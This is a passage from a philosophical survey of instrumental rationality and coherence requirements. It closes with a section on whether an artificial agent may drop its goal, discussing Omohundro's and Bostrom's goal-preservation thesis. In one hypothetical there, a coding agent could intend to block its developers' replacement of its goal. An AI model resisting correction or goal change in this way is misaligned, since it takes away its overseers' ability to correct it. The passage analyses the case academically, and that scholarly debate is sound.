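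Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth because he thinks no special standards govern the step from ends to means. Suppose one teacher believes he ought to care about teaching well but, through weakness, doesn't. Another cares and believes teaching well requires detailed comments on essays, but can't bring himself to write them. Only the second has failed to take the means to an end, but both show the same weakness. Chronic dithering can likewise stop someone from adopting an obviously good end or from pursuing one she has. In his reply to critics, Raz wrote that when a missing intention is irrational, the agent has violated general principles that aren't about means at all. Sylvan regards Raz's objections as special cases of wider doubts about coherence, which Kolodny had explored.

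Raz does think that having an end can make a difference to one's reasons. Running a marathon on 20 August matters more to someone who is trying to run one every day that month than to someone who is merely curious about marathons, but only if the project is worth pursuing. If the race is worth swimming, the swimmer has a reason to register because of what is good about the race, and her incoherence adds nothing to that reason.

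Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that taking the means to one's ends is part of functioning well as an agent, but denies that this accounts for all of the normative significance of the instrumental principle. Friends who tell the swimmer that she is incoherent are urging her to change something, and she will probably feel some pressure to do so, whereas an optician who tells a man that his eyesight is poor is only assessing him. Raz can partly answer this. He holds that people normally believe their ends are worth having, so the pressure she feels may come from her belief that the race is worthwhile.

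Raz's criticism applies only to agents with rational capacities, which are capacities to recognise what calls for a response and to respond to it. He distinguishes failures of these capacities from clumsiness. People who drop things or confuse left and right achieve fewer of their ends, but that doesn't make them irrational. A coding agent that tries to request a review and fails because of a broken connection is more like them. Departing from its designers' specification wouldn't be enough to show that the agent is irrational either, since a dishwasher can do that. Raz allows that some animals pursue ends, consider alternatives and try again after failing, though they can't reason about which ends to have. He argues that humans' ability to assess ends also changes how they reason about means. An artificial agent that can only pursue the ends its instructions assign would be closer to the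 animals.

### Kolodny on what the agent already thinks

Kolodny tries to explain why coherence seems to have authority over us even though it has none. On his "transparency account", when the swimmer's friends tell her that rationality requires her to register, they are pointing out that she already believes she has conclusive reason to register, although they appear to be citing a rule. From her point of view, the advice carries the weight of her own reasons. But she may be wrong about those reasons, and if the race is a terrible idea, she ought to give it up, whatever she believes.

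The account applies most easily to people who believe they ought to do something but don't intend to do it. The swimmer has no belief about what she ought to do, so Kolodny needs a way to bring one in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-step way to do this. First, an incoherent agent can normally know that she is incoherent and that at least one of her attitudes needs to change, so she ought to form a view about which one. Second, rationality requires her to follow that view. This would explain why she seems to do something right even when she makes the wrong change, since she is at least acting on her own judgment.

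A woman who intends to kill her boss provides a counterexample to Kolodny's account. She believes she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee, which she does not yet intend, and she knows she ought to abandon the plan. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the coffee. She has acted against her reasons and her own judgment about them, but she still seems to have satisfied *some* requirement by becoming coherent. We can't identify that requirement using Kolodny's two steps. This looks like a serious problem because Kolodny explains coherence in terms of following one's own judgment, and she became coherent by going against hers.

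Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that the account also fails at its main task of explaining why rationality appears normative. Part of the difficulty is that we call other people irrational. Our criticism of the swimmer seems to have authority of its own, and it isn't obvious why her opinion about her reasons would give it that authority. Kolodny published a reply in the same year.

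A related theory replaces beliefs about reasons with "apparent reasons", which are the reasons an agent would have if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes the building is on fire has an apparent reason to leave even if she has never thought about reasons. Way and Schroeder have both defended versions of this theory. Way argues that it keeps rationality normative in one sense, because someone who thinks there are no reasons for anything would have to deny that a fire would give her a reason to leave. Kiesewetter objects that this sense is merely technical, because the fact that she would have a reason to leave if the building were burning doesn't give her a reason to leave when it isn't.

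The transparency account applies only to agents that make judgments about reasons. A coding agent might pursue the Friday release only because its instructions assign it, with no view about whether the release is worth shipping or a review worth requesting. The requirement would then have no judgment to reflect. The theory of apparent reasons requires only beliefs about the world, but they must be beliefs that would give the agent reasons if true. It is an open question whether a customer's deadline could give software a reason to do anything.

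### Always at least one mistake

Kolodny, Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have explored the idea that incoherence is always a sign of some other failure. On this view, there may be no reason to be coherent as such, but whenever someone's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them goes against her reasons. This is plainly true of the madman who intends to start a nuclear war but won't intend to press the button, because he ought not to have that end, whatever else he thinks. It is harder to show that it holds for everyone.

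The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a derivation meant to show that the swimmer ought to intend to register if her end and her means-end belief are both in order. They are in order if it is not the case that she ought to lack either of them.

1. If someone has a belief, and it is not the case that she ought to lack it, she ought to have it. So the swimmer ought to believe that she will race only if she intends to register.
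2. If it is not the case that someone ought to lack an intention, she ought to have it. So the swimmer ought to intend to race.
3. People ought to intend an end only if they ought to achieve it. So she ought to race.
4. If someone ought to achieve an end, and ought to believe that she will achieve it only if she intends the means, she ought to intend the means. So she ought to intend to register.

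If all four premises are true, an incoherent agent has an end or a belief she ought not to have, or lacks an intention she ought to have.

The first premise rules out evidence that permits a belief without requiring it. Some philosophers think such evidence exists and could, for instance, allow someone to be either 60 or 61 per cent confident of rain. The swimmer's evidence about the registration rules probably isn't like that, so the premise may hold in her case. Anyone who counts Kavka's prize as a reason has grounds to doubt the third premise, because the prize supports intending to drink the toxin without supporting drinking it.

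Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate is a problem for the fourth premise. Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can review it only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. Many people conclude that he ought to decline, even though accepting is a necessary means to something he ought to do. Kiesewetter objects that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter would rather say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review.

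The second premise is the most problematic. Suppose you ought to take a can of beans from a shelf that holds two equally good cans. You are permitted to intend to take the left one, but it is false that you ought to, because the right one would do. As with the optional trip for groceries, you could then intend to take the left can, know that this requires reaching left, and not intend to reach left, without any of these attitudes being at fault on its own.

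Schroeder, Kolodny and Lord suggest that if you have equal reason to take either of two cans, intending to take the left one gives you an extra reason to take it, so you now ought to. Broome and Brunero have criticised the idea that intentions create reasons in this way. The idea also seems too strict, because it implies that you would do something wrong by idly switching to the can on the right.

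Kiesewetter's answer is that an intention one won't carry out tends to waste resources. A second derivation in the encyclopedia works in a similar spirit and avoids the second premise altogether. It evaluates combinations of intentions, because having one intention can affect one's reasons for another. If you intend to water the garden this afternoon, for example, you have less reason to intend to dry the laundry there. Suppose that the coding agent ought to have its means-end belief but does not intend to request a review:

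1. It ought to believe that it does not intend to request a review.
2. It ought to believe that it will release on Friday only if it has that intention, so it ought to believe that it will not release on Friday.
3. As long as it ought to believe this, it has no reason to intend the release, because the intention would be pointless.
4. There is always some reason against having an intention.
5. So, without the intention to request a review, it has more reason to give up the release than to keep it as an end.

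Perhaps the agent still ought to intend both the review and the release. The conclusion is only that intending the release without the review is never the combination it ought to have, because intending neither is always better. This also resolves the case of the beans, because intending to take the left can without intending to reach for it is worse than intending neither, even though you were free to choose either can.

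The first step is the weakest. A busy swimmer may believe she has decided to register when she has only thought about it. If she isn't at fault for that mistake, her evidence may suggest she will race, and her intention to race won't look pointless to her. A BDI program can avoid this mistake by reading its own stack of intentions. A language model has no such stack, and it could report an intention that its later behaviour doesn't support.

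The third step is also open to question. Suppose the swimmer is never going to register for the race, but intending to race makes her train harder all month. Her intention then does her some good. Defenders could dismiss this as the wrong kind of reason, since it concerns the benefits of having the intention. But if the drawback in step 4 is that an intention takes up attention, that is the same kind of reason, and they would have to dismiss it too.

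Even a successful derivation would not explain why an agent seems to put something right when it becomes coherent by responding badly to its reasons. Suppose the coding agent ought to keep its belief, keep the release as its end and intend the review. Instead it drops the belief for no good reason, drops the release, and still doesn't intend the review. It is no longer incoherent, though it has responded badly to its reasons throughout. Coherence may be a necessary condition of intending the review, as the agent ought to, but meeting such a condition is too easy to count as putting something right. Another necessary condition is "either intending the review or being incoherent", which the agent could have met just by staying incoherent.

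These derivations apply only to agents that have reasons for their attitudes. The second also requires that the agent's intentions use up some of its resources and that the agent can be expected to know when it lacks an intention. If a program could store an unlimited number of intentions without using up any resources, keeping an idle one would be pointless but harmless, and step 5 would fail.

### Reasons to be coherent as such

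Bratman, Way and Alex Worsnip each try to meet Kolodny's challenge by saying what the reason for coherence is.

Bratman argues that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that being means-end coherent is part of doing so. This argument suits single occasions better than Korsgaard's argument about agency. The swimmer remains an agent if she neglects one form, but she isn't governing herself with respect to the race while she neglects it. Bratman has had to restrict the reason to people who can revise their ends, and he still needs to show that they have it in every remaining case, including that of a murderer who could give up his plan but doesn't want to. Perhaps even the murderer has some reason to govern himself, which much stronger reasons outweigh. But then it isn't true that he ought to be coherent, and Broome's complaint about mere reasons applies again.

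Other writers have tried to derive a reason for coherence from different goods. Ralph Wedgwood appeals to doing what is worth choosing, and Carl Mildenberger to being someone whom others can interpret. Interpretability is appealing in a coding agent, whose human colleagues have to work out what it will do next, but they could interpret an agent with one inconsistent plan well enough, just as the swimmer's friends can understand that she dreads forms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has yet shown, for any proposal of this type, both that coherence always serves the good in question and that everyone always has a reason to pursue it.

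In 2012, Way pointed to the effort that means-end incoherence wastes. Someone who intends an end keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take steps towards it. If she doesn't intend a means that she needs, this effort is wasted. The swimmer has arranged a lift, set an alarm for five and turned down dinner for a race she won't swim.

Raz made a relevant point against a different theory, that people who intend the impossible without realising it may put a lot of effort into it, while someone who takes no steps towards her end avoids that effort. The swimmer looks more incoherent the less she does about the race, but she also wastes less. Way can answer that the intention still takes up some of her attention. It probably does, but the amount could be tiny, and it is hard to believe that this makes incoherence a serious failing. Ends that people can't give up raise another difficulty.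 Waste is a drawback of *having* the intention, so it looks like a state-given reason, and Way holds that state-given reasons pass to necessary means. If so, the smoker who can't stop intending to smoke has a small reason to intend to buy cigarettes after all.

Bratman's reason, self-governance, and Way's reason, wasted effort, apply to different kinds of agent. Bratman's applies to the coding agent only if it directs its own life, or at least a range of activity, and can reconsider the release. It can't reconsider if a program restores the release as its end before every step. Way's reason applies to any agent with limited resources. Software uses computing power to track a goal, but the company that runs it pays for that power. Whether the agent itself loses anything depends on whether it has a better use for the resources.

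Worsnip (2021) argues that considerations of coherence are reasons to structure one's deliberation in a certain way, by treating incoherent combinations as off-limits, rather than reasons to have or lack any attitude. When the swimmer thinks about tomorrow, she may consider racing and registering, or doing neither, but she should not weigh racing without registering as a third option. Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to deliberate in this way, and he doesn't derive this from any further benefit.

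An advantage of this proposal is that it gives the tyrant no reason to intend murder, only a reason to leave one combination off his list. It also weakens the objection that coherence is the wrong kind of reason for a belief, because nobody is citing coherence in support of a belief. Kiesewetter and others have criticised the proposal. One worry is that it hardly covers agents who aren't deliberating. The swimmer who never thinks about the form hasn't put a forbidden option on her list, but she is still incoherent. Worsnip could reply that she would have to rule out her present combination if she started to deliberate. That seems true, but it makes her fault depend on a deliberation she hasn't begun.

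Worsnip thinks an agent must be able to compare options and exclude some in advance. The filter in the 1988 robot design by Bratman and his co-authors did something very similar. A language model that writes out several possible plans before choosing one at least appears to do this too.

### Pressure in place of requirements

Most of the accounts so far assume that every incoherent agent violates a requirement, and then try to explain what gives the requirement authority. Daniel Fogal (2020) rejects this assumption. He argues that general requirements of coherence all have counterexamples, for instance when people aren't in a position to know their own attitudes. He proposes instead that attitudes exert rational *pressure*, which comes in degrees. The swimmer's intention and her means-end belief together press her towards intending to register. If she also believes that she ought to spend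 the day with her sick sister, that belief presses her to drop the race. How rational it is for her to register depends on how these pressures compare overall.

Fogal's model allows for degrees, so it can accommodate the fact that incoherence about a life's ambition seems worse than incoherence about a can of beans, which is awkward to explain in terms of requirements. The model also removes Broome's objection to mere reasons, which assumed that something strict needed explaining. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) gives up general requirements too, but replaces them with dispositions. She argues that incoherent people typically manifest dispositions that would make them bad at following the norms that do matter, a view close to Raz's.

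Appealing to pressure doesn't obviously answer Kolodny's question, though. The madman's intention to start a nuclear war puts him under pressure to push the button, but we can still ask whether that gives him any reason to push it. If it does, his intention has created a reason to do something terrible. If it doesn't, Fogal has described structural rationality without showing that anyone ought to care about it. The second option seems more plausible, and it leaves Fogal's model compatible with Kolodny's scepticism. It also makes the model easy to apply to artificial agents, because an agent needs only intentions and beliefs to be under pressure. It needn't govern itself, incur losses or make judgments about reasons.

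Lisa Bastian (2025), in *The Normativity of Rationality*, proposes an imperfect duty to be coherent. Imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, leave people some freedom about when and how to comply. Such a duty would fit the fact that people seem to have better reasons to be coherent in general than to be coherent every time. The swimmer could neglect one form without breaching the duty, just as someone can pass one collection box and still be charitable. But the duty would then not explain what is wrong with her on this occasion, and it would apply to a coding agent only if software can have duties.

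## Attempts to explain the requirement by belief or by success, 2006 to today

Even if nobody has a reason to be coherent as such, something is wrong with the means-end incoherent swimmer. Cognitivists about practical rationality think the problem is in her beliefs. Philosophers are already familiar with the idea that beliefs have to fit together, and many think that intending to do something involves some belief about doing it. Gilbert Harman (1976) and David Velleman (1989) developed early cognitivist theories, and much of the later debate concerns versions that Wallace and Setiya published in 2006 and 2007.

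### Believing that one will succeed

The strong version of cognitivism assumes that people believe they will do whatever they intend to do. Applied to the swimmer, the argument runs as follows:

1. She intends to race, so she believes that she will race.
2. She believes that she will race only if she intends to register.
3. Rationality requires that if people believe P, and believe that if P then Q, they also believe Q. (Philosophers call this requirement closure.)
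4. So she is required to believe that she intends to register, or else to give up one of the other two beliefs.

If she stops believing that she will race, then on the strong version she no longer intends to race, so she is no longer means-end incoherent. Giving up her means-end belief also removes the incoherence. Both results match the wide-scope reading. On that reading, the other way to become coherent is to intend to register, but closure requires only that she *believe* she intends to register. If that belief were false, she would satisfy closure and still be means-end incoherent.

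A cognitivist could close this gap by claiming that nobody is ever wrong about what they intend, but people make mistakes about their other attitudes, and it is hard to see why intentions should be different. Setiya allows for these mistakes but argues that they are irrational in this context. The strong version then needs two requirements on belief: closure and a ban on false beliefs about one's own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a false belief is not usually incoherent, so Setiya has to explain why it is here. Suppose the swimmer remembers opening the registration page and telling a friend that she was about to fill it in, and wrongly concludes that she has decided to register. Her beliefs still fit together well enough.

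Bratman also denies that people always believe they will do what they intend. In one of his examples, a cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but has no view about whether he will, because he knows he tends to go on autopilot once he is riding. In another, a man recently decided to go shopping on Thursday instead of Friday but has temporarily forgotten this. He intends to go on Thursday, yet he thinks he intends to go on Friday, and he may not believe he will go on Thursday.

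Broome suggested a weaker assumption, that people who believe they intend something also believe they will do it. The shopper is not a counterexample to this, because he doesn't believe he intends to go on Thursday. The cyclist still is, because he knows what he intends. Broome's assumption also can't explain why the instrumental principle applies to intentions that people have forgotten.

Harman defends the strong version by saying that people who doubt they will succeed intend only to *try*. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, tests this on a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but isn't sure that he can. The man believes he will lift it only if he bends his knees, but he doesn't intend to bend them, so he seems means-end incoherent. Yet he knows from last time that he can try to lift the log without bending his knees, so if his end is only to try, he isn't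 neglecting anything he considers necessary. Harman's defence therefore preserves the assumption about belief but leaves cognitivism unable to explain a case it was meant to explain.

Velleman's defence is that "intend" has two meanings. It can refer to outcomes that the agent regards as settled or to mere goals, and only the first involves believing that one will succeed. But Brunero argues that the man with the log is open to the same criticism even if lifting it is merely his goal. If he is right, calling an end a goal or an aim doesn't exempt anyone from the instrumental principle. That would be a problem for the earlier suggestion that someone with only a slim chance of arriving on time by bicycle merely aims to do so.

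Velleman also argues that the instrumental principle would make no sense without the strong assumption. Suppose he intends to fly to Chicago on Tuesday but often forgets trips he has planned, so he doesn't believe that he will go. Why should he have to spend money on a ticket? Brunero replies that Velleman doesn't have to, because the wide-scope requirement also allows him to give up the trip. He might sensibly give it up after seeing the fare even if he had been confident of going.

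Velleman also argues that people couldn't coordinate around an intention if the agent herself doubted that she would carry it out. But people often coordinate around probabilities. A basketball player who knows that her teammate intends to score moves into position for a rebound, which she wouldn't do if she assumed that the shot would go in.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, defend the still stronger view that intending to do something is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. This explains why someone who intends to do something also believes she will do it, but it doesn't by itself close the gap in the argument. Closure would still require the swimmer to believe that she intends to register. On this view, that is a belief about one of her own beliefs, and she could be wrong about it too.

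### Believing that success is possible

Wallace assumes only that people who intend an end believe it is *possible* that they will achieve it. Rao and Georgeff had used much the same assumption as an axiom for their software agents. If the swimmer is aware of what she does and doesn't intend, then on Wallace's version she believes all of the following:

- It is possible for me to race.
- It is possible for me to race only if I intend to register.
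- I do not intend to register.

These beliefs contradict one another whether or not she thinks the race is worthwhile. This fits Wallace's aim of explaining how the principle can apply to people who don't endorse their own ends, such as skilled procrastinators.

The cyclist is no longer a counterexample, because he thinks he may well stop at the bookshop. The shopper is still a problem if Thursday is a holiday and he hasn't found out whether the shops will be open, because he might intend to go without any belief about whether he can. That would be careless planning, but it seems possible. The swimmer may also fail to notice that she hasn't formed the intention to register. Wallace answers that rationality requires her to notice this, which is more plausible for a step she considers necessary than for everything she doesn't intend.

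Brunero's main objection is that Wallace has misdescribed the means-end belief. Let R stand for "I race", T for "I intend to register" and ◇ for "it is possible that". The two descriptions are:

- Wallace: ◇R → T
- Brunero: ¬◇(R ∧ ¬T)

Brunero describes the swimmer as believing that she can't race *without* intending to register. That belief is consistent with her other two, just as one can consistently believe that Hank can go to Nashville, that he can't go there without going to Tennessee, and that he isn't going to Tennessee. Brunero's description seems better than Wallace's. If Wallace's were right, a swimmer who noticed that she lacked the intention would have to conclude that she *can't* race, when she should conclude only that she won't.

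Wallace might reply that "possible" here means "not ruled out by anything I believe". But a swimmer can see clearly that she needs the intention to register and doesn't have it, and these beliefs rule out her racing. If intending to race involved believing that nothing she believes rules it out, she could intend to race only while she missed this conflict among her beliefs. Once she saw it, she would no longer count as intending to race, so lacking the intention to register would not make her incoherent. The swimmer's friends made the same mistake when they refused to believe that anyone could neglect a necessary means to something she really intended.

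Bratman adds that Wallace's assumption can't explain why it is irrational to intend both to go to tonight's game and not to go. Someone can consistently believe that going and not going are each possible.

### Evidence favours giving up

Brunero thinks cognitivists would do best to assume even less, namely that people don't intend what they believe they *certainly won't* do. The swimmer believes that she doesn't intend to register, and that without this intention she certainly won't race. Closure then requires her to conclude that she certainly won't race, unless she revises one of those beliefs. If she concludes this, she no longer intends to race.

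Some philosophers doubt even this assumption. Elizabeth Anscombe described a prisoner who is as certain as possible that he will break down under torture, yet intends not to. Richard Holton finds the example convincing. Brunero replies that the prisoner may intend only to hold out as long as he can, which the prisoner doesn't think impossible. Brunero adds that someone certain of failure would have no use for further planning, which is a large part of what intentions are for.

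This version still has trouble with a swimmer who wrongly believes that she intends to register. Brunero suggests that cognitivists should accept that she isn't irrational. People who don't know what means their ends require don't violate the instrumental principle, so perhaps people who don't know what they intend don't violate it either. The suggestion is reasonable, but it means that some cases that fit the standard formula no longer count as irrational.

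Brunero nevertheless rejects cognitivism because it has the wrong implications for how people should escape incoherence. People who find that their beliefs conflict should revise them to fit the evidence. The swimmer normally has excellent evidence, from introspection, that she doesn't intend to register. If her means-end belief is also secure, the evidence supports only the conclusion that she won't race. Under the requirements on belief, people would then nearly always have to give up their ends, whereas the instrumental principle allows them to take the means instead.

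A cognitivist could correctly reply that the swimmer can change the evidence by deciding to register, but the evidence gives her no reason to decide that. She would decide to register because the race is worth a tedious form. That is a reason for action, which the requirements on belief don't cover. I think this is where cognitivism fails, because the problem remains even if every incoherent agent also has incoherent beliefs.

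Cognitivism also explains rather little. Brunero notes that nobody has given a cognitivist explanation of what is wrong with believing that one ought to do something without intending to do it. Anyone who accepts Raz's doubts about whether contradictory beliefs always call for revision can raise the same doubts about cognitivist explanations.

### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

In his 2020 book on instrumental rationality, Brunero tries to explain the requirement by what beliefs and intentions aim at. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention succeeds only if the agent does what she intends. If the swimmer's means-end belief is true, her intention will fail, because she doesn't intend to register. If she races anyway, her belief was false. So at least one of the two attitudes must fail. Byeong Lee (2025) calls this view a "non-normative disjunctivism", since it implies that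 one attitude or the other fails without implying that she ought to change either.

Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, develops a similar idea into a general test. He lists what would have to be true for each of a person's attitudes to succeed, adds the facts about which attitudes she has and lacks, and checks whether the result is contradictory. For the swimmer, the list is:

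- She races. (Her intention succeeds.)
- She races only if she intends to register. (Her means-end belief succeeds.)
- She does not intend to register. (A fact about her attitudes.)

The conditions for success imply only that she intends to register, so they are consistent until we add that she doesn't. By contrast, if someone intends to go to the game and also intends not to go, the conditions for success already contradict each other. A conflict can also arise because a person has an intention, rather than because she lacks one. Suppose a woman intends to go shopping, believes that she will go only if she does not intend to stay at home, and intends to stay at home. Her intention to go shopping and her belief can't both succeed while she intends to stay at home.

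Many sensible attitudes also fail. If the pool burns down tonight, a swimmer who has registered won't race either. But her failure depends on the fire, while the incoherent swimmer's attitudes would not all succeed whatever happened at the pool. This explains why we can recognise incoherence without knowing whether the race is a good idea or what registration involves.

Fink defines an attitude's success in terms of the dispositions essential to it. An intention disposes people to bring something about, and a belief disposes them to abandon it if they become aware that it is false. Someone who met the love of her life at a bar might regard the trip as a success, but that isn't what makes her intention to go to the bar successful. The BDI program's stack of plans and belief updates fit this definition reasonably well.

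The success account avoids most of the problems with cognitivism. The cyclist's and the shopper's intentions succeed only if they do what they intend, whether or not the cyclist expects to stop or the shopper remembers his plan. The account also treats taking the means and dropping the end alike, since either removes the guarantee of failure. And it can explain what the woman who plans to kill her boss achieves by forming the intention to poison the coffee. Her attitudes can now all succeed, even though it would be much worse if they did.

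Another of Brunero's examples supports the account, although he uses it to argue against Velleman. A farmer grows five kinds of fruit and each day takes four of them, chosen at random, to market. A customer who knows this can expect that she will probably be able to buy any one kind, but it would be irrational for her to intend to buy all five. This is irrational even if she doesn't believe that any particular purchase will succeed, because the purchases can't all succeed.

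Supporters disagree about how far the idea extends. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, apply it to coherence in general, holding that attitudes are coherent if, and because, it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world. Fink also applies it to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and to people who don't intend what they believe they ought to do. Brunero doubts that it can explain these cases. Brunero's narrower claim is easier to defend, because success is fairly clear for beliefs and intentions but much less clear for preferences. Fink has to give different success conditions for preferences that consist of desires and those that consist of conditional intentions.

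The simple test also counts too many people as irrational. Someone who believes that Batman is a hero and Bruce Wayne isn't has beliefs that can't both be true, but she may have no way of knowing that they are the same man. Fink therefore adds three conditions. The contradiction must follow by formal logic alone, the person must be capable of inferring it, and she must not have a justified belief that the inference is invalid or that the contradiction is true. Under these conditions, a program that couldn't infer the contradiction wouldn't be irrational, even if its goals and plans could never succeed together.

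The conditions don't help with the preface paradox. An author has good evidence for every statement in her book, and good evidence that every book contains errors. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable. Fink excuses her only if she has a sophisticated defence of the view that some contradictions are true, and he thinks very few people do. Intentions raise a similar problem. Suppose a coding agent intends to deliver each of thirty releases on time, but its records give it good reason to believe that at least one will be late. Its attitudes can't all succeed, but it is hard to say which it should give up. The impossibility of joint success may therefore be too broad a test of irrationality, even if it identifies what is wrong with the swimmer.

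Neta (2014) argues in *Coherence* that nobody can explain the kind of coherence that rationality requires without using the notion of rationality. This challenges Fink, who wants to reduce structural irrationality to something else. Fink's basic test mentions only attitudes, success and contradiction, but his last condition excuses people whose beliefs are *justified*, and it is doubtful whether he can say what justifies a belief without appealing to rationality. Brunero's narrower explanation of the swimmer's case doesn't need that condition.

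## Whether an artificial agent may drop its goal, 2008 to today

A swimmer who intends to win a race but won't do what winning requires can end this incoherence by giving up the race. An influential argument about artificial intelligence implies that a rational machine would rarely give up its goal in this way. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal-seeking system would try to stop its goals from changing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a similar claim in 2012. For example, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it still has that goal next year, so it has an instrumental reason to keep the goal.

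Goal preservation is part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that a few things, such as survival, resources and an unchanged goal, help with so many goals that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever else they want. *Instrumental succession* explains that Omohundro's "drives" were tendencies, not psychological urges, and that Bostrom wrote of "instrumental values" because "drives" suggested human motives. Other papers, including *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), list goal preservation under names such as "goal content integrity" and "utility function preservation". *Institutional AI* (2026) still gives the argument in almost its original form.

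The wide-scope reading lets an artificial agent comply with the instrumental principle by dropping its goal, as the coding agent could by dropping the Friday release. If the argument is right, though, a rational agent won't do this, because it will already have taken steps to keep its goal.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis concerns only means. Bostrom combines it with his orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He therefore can't assume that a superintelligent machine will have good reasons for its goal.

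Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She has failed by the standard of her old goal, but she no longer has that goal. They conclude only that dropping a goal is not in itself instrumentally irrational. They don't predict that machines will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely.

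This may sound wrong because the goals that come to mind are ones people have reason to keep. A pacifist is surely sensible to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, but his belief that killing is wrong gives him a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the instrumental value of keeping his goals. People may also harm themselves by abandoning a goal that makes their lives go well. A machine that counts grains of sand might have no view about whether counting is worthwhile and no well-being to lose.

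### Marian's wall

Another example from Southan and colleagues, simplified here, makes the disagreement clearer. Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Her goal will disappear overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she knows that if it disappears she will never finish the wall. She paints all day and goes to bed without pressing the button. By the reasoning of Southan and colleagues, she is not instrumentally irrational on either day, because she works towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second, when she does no painting.

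Critics reply that she is irrational on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still has the goal of painting the wall, and she can see that she won't paint it unless she keeps that goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to an end she has at the time, and she neglects that means.

Southan and colleagues call this the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to act now to ensure that one will later lack a necessary means, as Marian would if she threw away the paint she needs tomorrow. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time the wall goes unfinished, Marian no longer has the goal of finishing it, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

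This answer depends on when the end fails, but the standard formula applies when the agent neglects the means. On the first evening, Marian intends to finish the wall, believes she will finish it only if she now intends to press the button, and does not intend to press it. She meets all three of the formula's conditions, and it makes no exception for any kind of means. Suppose the swimmer lets registration close on Friday and then catches a fever that makes her forget the race by Saturday morning. She no longer has the goal when she misses the race, but she was still incoherent on Friday. Southan and colleagues could say that registering is an ordinary means and so falls outside their exception. But their reason for the exception, that the failure comes after the goal has gone, would also excuse the swimmer.

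The exception is more plausible for goals that people want to achieve only if they still have them at the time. Ronya presumably doesn't want to eat cake on Tuesday if she will have stopped caring about cake by then, so losing the goal doesn't make her worse off. But Marian may want the wall to be blue whether or not she will care tomorrow, in which case the critics are right about her.

It doesn't follow that Marian has to press the button. She could decide on the first evening that the wall looks fine as it is. On both readings, she may give up the goal of painting it immediately, but she may not keep intending to paint it while she lets the goal expire. Southan and colleagues therefore seem right about Ronya and wrong about Marian.

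Most agents never face Marian's choice, because goals usually last without anyone intending them to. An agent need not intend what will happen anyway, as in Broome's example of the traveller with the donkey. The instrumental principle applies to goal preservation only when the agent believes it will lose the goal unless it acts.

Suppose a coding agent intends to get a release out on Friday. On Wednesday, its developers announce that they will replace its goal that night, and the agent believes the release will go out on Friday only if it now intends to block the change. The agent would be incoherent if it kept intending the release but did not intend to block the change. But it can coherently let the developers make the change if it stops intending the release. The instrumental principle alone never requires the agent to resist, though it doesn't favour cooperation either.

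A narrow requirement on *processes* would be stricter, because the agent would violate it by giving up the release. As before, this would be true even if the agent had learned that the release was a bad idea.

Critics also point out that an agent has to start abandoning its goal while it still has it. For humans this hardly matters, because deciding not to paint a wall is the same as giving up the intention to paint it. But a program may have to edit a stored goal, and the edit may take effect only at the next step. If the stored goal still guides the program during the edit, the program is working towards and against the same end at once. To avoid this, it would have to stop intending the end before making the edit, which would mean that the stored goal was never quite the same thing as its intention.

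### Requirements that hold over time

Southan and colleagues argue that the agent is not irrational at any moment. Tenenbaum's work suggests that this might not be enough to show that the agent is rational, because someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it (an idea discussed in Andreou 2023). Suppose a woman wants to write a novel but plays cards today instead. One day makes no difference to a novel, and the same is true tomorrow. After ten years of this she has written nothing, yet we can't name a day on which she should have stopped playing cards.

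The idea fits Tenenbaum's view, summarized in *Rational Powers in Action III*, that instrumental rationality governs actions that take time and have gaps. Painting a wall over two days has a gap while the painter sleeps, so Marian's goal would disappear in the middle of an action if it disappeared during the night.

But the novelist has her goal for the whole ten years and is at fault for not pursuing it, whereas Ronya and Marian have theirs for only part of the time. To find fault with them, we would need a requirement that applies across a change of goal. Plausibly, an agent who intends something on Monday and doesn't reconsider it is required to still intend it on Tuesday. Ronya satisfies this requirement because she reconsidered. Marian violates it, unless we decide that losing her goal overnight was more like a blow to the head than a failure of reason.

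Even this requirement is much weaker than what Omohundro and Bostrom expect of a rational machine. It forbids agents to let their goals drift, but it allows them to change their minds and doesn't oblige them to protect their goals from anyone else.

It also leaves out an agent that reconsiders too often. A robot might decide on Monday to paint, on Tuesday to plaster and on Wednesday to tile, each time sincerely abandoning the earlier job. It would be coherent at every moment but never finish anything. The problem, according to Bratman's argument for stable intentions, is that an agent with such habits will achieve very little by the standard of *any* of the goals it has had. This is a good reason to build machines that don't reconsider constantly, but it doesn't give a machine a reason to keep a particular goal on a particular occasion.

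### Two ways to score the future

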